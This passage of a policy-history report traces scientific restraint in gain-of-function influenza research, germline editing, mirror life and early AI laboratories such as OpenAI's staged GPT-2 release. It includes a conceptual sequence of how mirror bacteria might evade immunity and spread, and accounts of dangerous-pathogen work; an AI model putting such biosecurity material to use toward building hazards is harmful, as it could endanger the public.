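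The board's objection to publication lasted about three months. The researchers revised their papers, and Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. There was also no good way to show the full methods only to people who needed them. Wolinetz lists obstacles to restricting biological research in general, including open records laws, export controls, and other scientists' need to check results. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, though six of its eighteen voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. Both papers appeared within the next three months.

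Gregory Breit's committee kept fission papers out of the journals in 1940, when editors and authors could see a war coming. The biosecurity board was not working under the threat of war, and it had no committee of trusted readers who could receive the details.

### The voluntary pause

In January 2012, while the board's first advice still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would voluntarily stop this kind of work for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year and met the most demanding grade of caution.

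However, Fouchier and Kawaoka paused their work only after they had made their viruses, whereas Paul Berg had stopped before putting tumour virus DNA into bacteria. The pause could prevent further experiments, but the existing viruses were still in their freezers, and the methods were in print by the summer. The researchers were also trying to defend their work as much as to reduce a risk. They said in their announcement that it was safe and important, and that governments and the public needed time to discuss it.

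The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 because they thought the discussion had achieved its purpose, though they had no new evidence that the danger was smaller than critics feared. Scientists with American funding had to wait until February, when the government issued new rules, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, would now review a proposal before funding it if the work might produce H5N1 viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. So the pause did lead to a safeguard, but it covered only one type of virus.

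### Accidents elsewhere stop the money

In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories made several embarrassing mistakes, though nobody fell ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it accidentally sent H5N1 to another laboratory in a sample of a milder virus. Workers at NIH's main campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

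On 17 October the government stopped new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) As the medical journalist Talha Burki pointed out, none of the well-known accidents of 2014 had involved gain-of-function work. They were still warning incidents, because they showed that some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country could lose track of what they were handling. According to Wolinetz, the debate shifted in 2014 from mainly whether to publish gain-of-function experiments to whether anyone should do them.

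NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work that it thought the pause covered. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports, citing then NIH director Francis Collins, that the pause ultimately stopped 21 studies and that 10 of them later received funding through exemptions. Some of the exempted studies were developing animals for testing treatments for MERS, a disease that was killing people at the time.

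The government imposed this halt three years after the ferret experiments. Most of the scientists who had asked for something like it did not do this kind of work themselves. The best-known critics were the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Michael Osterholm, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright and the public health specialist Tom Inglesby. The scientists who did the work were among the most confident, which fits Lahsen's account of climate modellers better than MacKenzie's certainty trough.

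### How likely is an accident?

Lipsitch and Inglesby published the best-known estimate in 2014, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They worked as follows:

1. They took the number of infections that American high-containment laboratories had recorded among staff who handled the most tightly regulated germs. There had been four in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
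2. They took estimates from mathematical models of the chance that one worker infected with a contagious new influenza virus would start an outbreak that nobody could stop. These ranged from 5 to 60 percent.
3. They multiplied the two, which gave a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent that a laboratory would start a pandemic in any one year.
4. They multiplied that by the number of people such a pandemic might kill. The expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

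At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic. The risk grows with the number of laboratories, so precautions that seemed adequate when two teams could do the work might not be enough when twenty can.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that the infection records came from laboratories unlike his own, which had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff. He multiplied the effects of these precautions and concluded that an accident of this kind should happen there less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk was more than a million times lower than his critics' estimates.

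The critics' estimate is rough, because it is based on four infections with germs that did not behave like influenza. But Fouchier's is much harder to believe, because it assumes that the barriers fail independently and that he had thought of everything that could go wrong. As with the calculations about igniting the atmosphere, most of the remaining risk is that the calculation is wrong. Lipsitch also worried less about equipment than about people, telling a reporter in 2017 that "accident after accident has been the result of human mistakes."

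Better data on laboratory accidents would help, but no single organization collects it. The Congressional Research Service says reporting rules differ between institutions, and some never report accidents to anyone outside. Wolinetz says there is very little evidence that germs have ever escaped from a laboratory and caused an outbreak. One case was in 2004, when researchers at a laboratory in Beijing caught SARS and passed it on to others, and one person died.

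### What is the work good for?

Defenders of these experiments think the bigger danger is outside the laboratory. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, and every infected bird gives H5N1 another chance to adapt to people. If two wild samples each contain a different worrying mutation, a virologist can combine the mutations and find out whether the resulting virus is viable, how severe a disease it causes and whether it spreads, perhaps years before the combination appears on a farm.

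Health officials could use that knowledge to watch for particular mutations in samples from birds and other animals. They could also decide in advance which strains to make vaccines against, since a vaccine takes months to produce. Some researchers also say the experiments help in designing drugs that work on whole families of viruses.

Critics answer that money spent on universal vaccines, faster manufacturing and computer models would protect more people at less risk. Defenders doubt that these can replace live experiments. Wolinetz says scientists are still a long way from predicting how a virus will behave from its structure, so some questions require an experiment.

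Lipsitch agrees that only dangerous experiments can show with certainty whether a particular strain could easily become contagious. He thinks the answer is of little use, because every strain in nature is different and a finding about one may not apply to another. The usefulness of the experiments seems to depend mainly on whether the same few changes make many strains dangerous. If so, the findings are a practical guide for surveillance. Otherwise, they describe viruses that would probably never have existed without the experiments.

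The record since 2011 doesn't settle the matter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed the benefits and risks of this research in *High Risk Research* (2026). It concluded that the research had taught scientists how germs infect people and cause disease. It found broad agreement that the research carries risks, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The evidence was thin, since seven of the eleven publications the GAO found were commentaries. Still, more than a decade after the ferret experiments, defenders might have been expected to have a clear example of such a vaccine or treatment.

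### Three reviews in five years

The 2014 pause ended on 19 December 2017. By then the biosecurity board had held six public meetings and commissioned a risk-benefit analysis of more than a thousand pages, but neither settled how large the risk was. The work restarted because HHS had finished designing a new procedure for approving it.

The new procedure covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs likely to spread widely and cause severe disease, and that someone has made more contagious or more harmful. Before NIH could fund a project involving these germs, a panel from across the department would judge it against eight criteria. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* lists them. For example, the project had to be scientifically sound and ethically justifiable, and there had to be no safer, equally effective way to answer the same question.

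Ebright objected that the policy did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Lipsitch called it a small step forward but thought researchers could always satisfy the rule about safer methods by asking a question so narrow that only a dangerous experiment would answer it. Inglesby would have liked to see the procedure working before the pause ended. Collins himself said the policy was not "a particularly significant change".

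Fouchier hoped to resubmit proposals that NIH had approved before the pause. Kawaoka's team had spent the pause studying parts of the problem without live virus and now planned to resume the experiments it had given up. Both men had lost up to three years of some of their research, much more than they lost in the voluntary pause, and neither had changed his mind about whether to do the work.

The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that HHS had reviewed three proposals under the new procedure by January 2023. NIH had referred all three, and the panel's advice was not binding. The pause had stopped 21 studies at once, but it used a different definition, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Researchers may have proposed less of the work, or NIH may have referred only the most obvious cases. The public could not tell which,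 because the panel met before any money was awarded, when applications are confidential. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) recommended that HHS set clearer terms for deciding what to refer and publish more about how it reviewed proposals. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

By the standard set at the start of this report, 2017 was a partial reversal, because researchers resumed the paused work without evidence that it had become safer. But they faced stricter review than before the pause, so absolute caution was higher than in 2014.

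### The dispute over COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic turned an argument among specialists into a political one. The Christian Science Monitor's *How risky is gain of function research* reports that the debate had previously stayed largely in scientific journals, workshops and advisory boards. In 2021, Republican senators questioned Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, about work the institute had helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where the first known COVID-19 cases appeared.

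In one project there, researchers had modified a bat coronavirus and shown that it could infect human cells. The viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19. Some critics said that the 2014 pause should have covered the project. Others replied that the unmodified virus could already infect human cells, so nobody had enhanced it. NIH concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules applied. The dispute shows how much a pause depends on its wording, because researchers and officials can sincerely disagree about what "enhanced" means and therefore about which work has to stop.

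Nobody has established how the pandemic began. In December 2024 the Republican majority of a House subcommittee concluded that it probably resulted from a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic members thought that a natural origin and an accident both remained plausible. The suspicion of an accident slowly changed policy. In 2022 the biosecurity board drafted advice to review more kinds of germs, including those that kill only a small share of the people they infect. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in the *New York Times* that COVID-19 had shown such a germ could still devastate the world if it was contagious enough.

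In May 2024, a new policy merged the 2017 review with older rules on research that someone could misuse, and extended both to many more germs, including some that threaten crops and livestock. Universities had a year to prepare. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) reported that the policy was narrower than a version officials had proposed the year before. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he was disappointed that the public would still learn little about individual projects.

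### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement arrived more than ten months late. For over a year, the strictest halt so far was in place while the rules for other research were unclear. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the older policies still applied to research that the order did not suspend.

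The suspension also stopped work that few people had considered a pandemic risk. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American rules, reports that 40 projects were suspended. About half were on tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, changing which species it infects, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The ban applies to any germ when the research meets these conditions, and it also covers mirror organisms.

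If a project might produce one of the outcomes but is not expected to produce the prohibited result, a single independent body will review it, normally within 90 days. The researchers must submit a plan for preventing that result. If it may have occurred anyway, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

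This is the first explicit American prohibition on such research, according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). How much it prohibits will depend on the second condition, since plenty of ordinary work on infectious disease could produce one of the seven outcomes in some germ. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for over a decade, said the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, also quotes the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government spent money on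 safer facilities and training.

Politicians imposed this halt fourteen years after the ferret experiments, largely because of a pandemic that may have had nothing to do with gain-of-function research. The people who do the work did not ask for it. Caution increased a great deal, but little of the increase came from virologists becoming more aware of the risks.

The prohibition also applies only to federal money. According to a 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is in the private sector. The government can threaten an institution's future grants, but it needs a new law to stop a company that doesn't seek federal grants. The ban doesn't bind other countries either, although the policy encourages them to stop too.

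The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed instructions, and universities until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until both the agencies' instructions and the independent review body are in place. Some suspended projects may then restart if reviewers decide they fall outside the ban. Banned projects have no exemption process like the one that let 10 of the 21 studies continue after 2014, only a promise to review the policy at least every four years.

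## Have scientists held back before a dangerous capability existed?

The influenza researchers who paused in 2012 had already made their viruses. Scientists have tried to stop earlier in two other fields, human germline editing and mirror life. Within three years, one researcher had created gene-edited babies despite calls for restraint. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ignored similar calls about mirror life, but nobody has had much to gain by doing so yet.

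### Edited babies

Germline editing makes genetic changes that a child can pass on. It became much easier after 2012, when biologists showed that a bacterial system called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. By early 2014 Chinese researchers had produced monkeys with edited genes, so a human baby with edited genes was no longer far off.

In March 2015, two groups asked for restraint within days of each other. Edward Lanphier and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even for research. Lanphier ran a company developing non-heritable gene editing for patients, and the group said a public outcry could hold back that kind of work. In *Science*, CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna joined Paul Berg, David Baltimore and others in discouraging attempts to make edited babies, but they did not call for a halt to laboratory research.

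In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organizers said it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They had no means of enforcing this. A 2017 report from the American academies dropped the requirement for broad public agreement, saying that trials for serious inherited diseases might be acceptable under strict oversight.

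In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls who had since been born. The edit was meant to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little benefit. Several American scientists had known of the plan, and some had advised against it, but none had warned the public. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that He Jiankui expected a Nobel Prize but got three years in prison, and that two colleagues received lighter sentences.

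Nearly everyone kept to the restraint, but it still failed. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the more people are able to act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will. Many people could have tried to edit embryos, because CRISPR is cheap and fertility clinics handle embryos every day.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on making gene-edited babies. Governments never agreed to one, although many countries already banned the practice and China made it a crime in 2021.

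By 2025 the field had also attracted investors. Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman to study whether heritable editing could be safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. The 2015 summit had called for safety research, and Preventive has not said that it would start a pregnancy even if the results were poor. But a company whose investors expect a return has a stronger reason than a university laboratory to conclude that editing is safe. According to Zadeh, He Jiankui, now free, still expects to be seen as a pioneer.

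### How mirror bacteria might spread

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its own chemistry would work normally, but the molecules other organisms use to recognize, attack or digest bacteria would often not fit its molecules.

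Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, described how such a bacterium might cause harm:

1. It enters the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, as ordinary bacteria regularly do.
2. The immune system may fail to detect it, because detection depends heavily on handedness.
3. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and use the pieces to trigger antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably produce antibodies.
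4. The bacterium multiplies in the body, living on nutrients that have no handedness.
5. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria cannot infect it, and many predators may be unable to eat it. It therefore persists and infects new hosts.

A mirror bacterium would have less food available than ordinary bacteria, so it would probably grow more slowly. Sebastian Oehm, one of the paper's authors, told Zadeh that its numbers would still rise exponentially if it multiplied faster than it died. Biologists could make it depend on a nutrient not found in nature, as they did with weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. But Adamala and colleagues think somebody else could remove that dependence fairly easily.

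Scientists have estimated that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

### Who raised the alarm?

Scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Researchers took little notice while the organisms seemed out of reach.

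Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the National Science Foundation and settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute remembers that everybody there thought the idea was cool and that nobody specialized in immunology or infectious disease. By December the foundation had awarded $4 million for work towards a mirror cell (Dillon, 2019, *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*).

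The doubts came from outside the project. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looks for catastrophic risks, began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019 to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted found one. The group that formed around Esvelt and Relman spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the danger. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the project's 2019 grant and told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself.

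In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Most had been sceptical at first, and some had regarded creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, that funders refuse to support attempts, and that nobody make a full set of mirror genes or proteins.

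No accident or new experiment had changed their minds. Much of the relevant knowledge existed in 2019, but it was scattered among people who rarely spoke to one another. So scientists can recognize a danger years ahead by reasoning about it, which is more than people usually expect of them. But the people closest to the work needed about five years, and questions from a stranger, to recognize this one. Laboratory progress probably helped too, since Relman says the argument was almost purely theoretical twenty years ago.

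### What funders and governments have done

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism, and UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers asked scientists to define clear limits. The American funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms.

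'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea' (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to build mirror life, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects to do so, some as recently as 2019. None of the measures could stop a determined private laboratory. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth", and wants funders and academic publishers to enforce the halt because scientists' careers depend on them.

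Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* why waiting for better evidence could be disastrous. There are few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

### Is the warning premature?

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror proteins and DNA, thinks the call for limits came too soon and reaches too far. In *Mirror of the unknown* (2025), he points out that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Meanwhile, dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and they provoke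 a milder immune response.

Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts the danger itself. He told Zadeh that an organism "not of this world" would face fierce competition and find little to eat. He also said that people were discussing the problem 25 years in advance. He asked what else such caution might prevent, and suggested that the same reasoning could have stopped the transistor. Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, thinks mirror life distracts from biological threats that already exist. Other critics note that some sugars on ordinary germs come in both mirror-image forms, and the immune system recognizes both.

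The argument about distance does little to weaken the warning. The warning also says that a mirror cell is at least ten years away, and laws and treaties take years to negotiate. Ellington's point about survival matters more, but nobody can safely settle it by releasing a mirror bacterium. Both sides want experiments with individual mirror molecules, which could show how the immune system responds to them without creating anything that reproduces.

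Zhu also accepts that banning dangerous mirror organisms should be uncontroversial. The practical dispute is about building a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs far more efficiently, and Zhu has been trying to build one since 2016. Glass thinks it would bring mirror life much closer. At a September 2025 workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Ellington himself suggested building one might be a red line. Other participants thought large obstacles would remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell, and the workshop did not seek a consensus.

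### What did these scientists give up?

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria gave up very little money. Funding for the largest share of the grant, $2.8 million to the University of California, San Diego, ended in August 2023, more than a year before the warning (National Science Foundation, 2019). Adamala chose not to seek a renewal, but her group had not made much progress on the mirror cell. The scientists also judged the benefits of mirror bacteria to be limited, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. They exempted most research on ordinary synthetic cells, the speciality of both Adamala and Glass, although progress there would also make a mirror cell easier to build.

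Adamala and others still gave up an ambition they had held for years, and they had to tell colleagues and funders that they had missed something important. That only just meets the definition of caution. There is less agreement about the ribosome, where restraint would also start to require somebody to give up a decade of work and perhaps a profitable class of drugs. Michael Kay of the University of Utah, who signed the 2024 warning, develops mirror drugs and has not decided whether to rule out the ribosome.

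Restraint can still be worthwhile when scientists give up little by it. A rule that nobody minds in 2026 may be impossible to pass once companies depend on the work, and investors can arrive quickly, as they did in germline editing. But the mirror biologists' conduct is weak evidence of what they would do if they had nearly finished a mirror cell and a rival was close behind.

### Technologies that nobody built

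The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Mirror life hardly qualifies, because the expected gains are small and its makers would share the danger. Germline editing is a better fit, since the child and its descendants bear most of the risk.

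Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is one of the most valuable cases in the group. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its potential value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But those benefits would be spread across the world, so no single country or company has given up close to that much. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on further case studies of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Restraint in these cases may have done harm, for instance by delaying a vaccine.

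A list of known cases cannot show how often restraint works. The atomic bomb and the ferret experiments are famous because somebody did the work, while a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no product, accident or public inquiry for historians to study. Suppose scientists pursue 50 dangerous ideas and abandon another 50, and historians hear about 45 of the pursued ideas but only 5 of the abandoned ones. Restraint would seem to work 10 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent.

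Collecting only technologies that nobody pursued creates the opposite bias. In 2017, gene-edited babies could have been on such a list as a success, but they would have had to come off it a year later, when the first were born. Scientists may also have left some of the listed technologies alone because they were too difficult or unprofitable, rather than out of restraint.

Selection also distorts any comparison between early and late caution. If the most careful communities abandon a technology while it is still remote, only less careful ones will reach the dangerous capability. That group may look careless even if each developer in it became more careful along the way.

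## How careful were AI laboratories while their models were weak?

Between 2018 and early 2023, AI models learned to write fluent text, but they could not carry out a serious cyberattack or work for long without human help. Developers who worried about catastrophe were mostly thinking of much stronger systems that nobody had built. How developers behaved in these years is a baseline for judging what they did once their models could cause real damage.

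### A promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, published a Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details were left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

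In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the promise would have removed OpenAI's reason to skimp on safety when competing with any rival that qualified. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and it would have to judge their values and prospects when it had the most to lose by stopping. The promise did not cover careless rivals, or commit OpenAI to stop if its own systems proved dangerous while nobody else was close. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affected society, which was a reason to join the race it feared.

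OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise in 2018, and it has never announced that a rival met the conditions. In February 2023 it still cited the promise as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It left the promise out of its new principles in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported, although the Charter stayed on its website.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It acted on that prediction ten months later, in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. When researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story and invented a biologist from the University of La Paz. GPT-2 often needed several tries to produce a good passage, but no earlier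 model had written such coherent ones.

AI researchers usually published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. But in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version of its new model, GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews and reports further motives for withholding the model. A senior OpenAI employee said that the decision was also "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing publication habits before stronger models made it urgent. OpenAI also wanted to shape the discussion before others released similar models, partly because Google researchers had mentioned realistic long articles as a possible use of their own work in January 2019.

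OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages during 2019:

| Month | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

Between releases, outside researchers studied how people might misuse GPT-2. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University experiment in which 72 percent of one group of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text but thought a practical system might need 99.9 percent or more.

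GPT-2 could clearly be misused, but when OpenAI released the full model in November, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers also found the full model's text only slightly more credible, scoring it 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size.

By then, withholding the model gave very little protection. Training a copy cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had made one. Some of them also held back their models. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind, then decided against it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of a similar model called Grover for some months, though its lead author thought it was more dangerous to keep such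 models from researchers, who needed them to build defences, than to release them. In August two researchers at Brown University published a model of GPT-2's full size. Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months.

### Did GPT-2 deserve such caution?

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, and The Next Web complained that a fairly ordinary technical improvement had produced headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. The charge is hard to refute because a laboratory that says its model has a dangerous new ability is also announcing a breakthrough, whether its motive is caution or publicity. OpenAI gained attention, but it had discussed the risks internally for months, and it kept funding research into misuse after the headlines faded.

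Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Five years after the episode, he wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the feared misuses did happen, but mostly with much better models released far later (Clark, 2024). He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had even encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. He also thought that restrictions could not have lasted because, by his estimate, the cost of training such a model had fallen more than a hundredfold.

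OpenAI later presented its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this "outsized caution" to the company's old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on the release, denied that this belief had played any part. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

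OpenAI was very cautious relative to the danger GPT-2 itself posed. It spent nine months studying and delaying a model that turned out to do little harm, though OpenAI couldn't have known this in February. It gave up little by waiting, since it had no product or customers.

### From open weights to paid access

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. Shevlane's senior source said that OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months and made it dull to avoid hype. The source admitted that a few months hardly counted, but said the wait was nerve-racking because a rival might publish first.

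OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. On 11 June 2020 it launched an interface (API) that let approved developers send text to the model and receive its replies. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described the API as OpenAI's first commercial product. OpenAI's stated reasons were that sales would help pay for its research and that it could cut off a customer who misused the model, whereas it could never take back published weights.

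The API had started early that year as a tool for OpenAI's staff. They soon noticed that it might make a good product, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 gave them a reason to show that the company could earn money.

One way to separate OpenAI's motives is to ask which decisions cost it money. Keeping the weights secret did not, because nobody pays for access to a model they can download. By the standard set at the start of this report, that secrecy was not caution in itself, even if it made people safer. Reviewing customers' applications and refusing some of them did cost money. The waiting list that OpenAI kept until November 2021 may have too, although a shortage of computing power may also have been a reason for it.

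The API was still a better safeguard than staged release. OpenAI could watch what customers did, and it later reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. The secrecy also lasted longer. Nobody had published an equivalent of GPT-3 by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it, mainly because few groups had the computers and engineers to build one. Developers that chose openness lost control quickly. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

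Critics who worried about AGI thought OpenAI was guarding against the wrong danger. Leahy, who by then studied language models full-time, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had thought it silly to just make models bigger. By showing that this worked, he said, OpenAI had done "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". Other laboratories would probably have discovered this soon anyway, since Google and others were already building larger models. But if Leahy is even partly right, OpenAI took great care over spam but much less to avoid starting a race.

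### Google holds back

Google kept its own chatbots from the public. When it described one called Meena in January 2020, it said it was not releasing a demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind these models, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed for a release and left that year to found a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google began letting some members of the public try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations, including one in which it was supposed to talk only about dogs.

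Google lost talented staff and probably its lead in a new market because of this restraint, but it was also protecting itself. Chatbots invent facts, which would embarrass a company that people rely on for accurate answers, and answering questions directly leaves fewer opportunities to show advertisements. In November 2022, Google's competitor Meta withdrew its science chatbot, Galactica, after three days of mockery for confidently stating nonsense.

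Anthropic's restraint is easier to attribute to concern about safety. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, it might have had the success that OpenAI had with ChatGPT a few months later.

### ChatGPT changes the calculation

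OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to the *New York Times*, managers had given staff about two weeks to prepare it, partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. The model was only a modest advance on what developers could already use through OpenAI's API, but now anyone could use it by typing in a box. A million people signed up within five days.

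Google's management responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red". In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that the company planned to speed up its safety and fairness reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. On 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. A Bard advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a pathological liar, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that it was not ready. Google replied that senior leaders had considered the concerns and approved a limited experiment.

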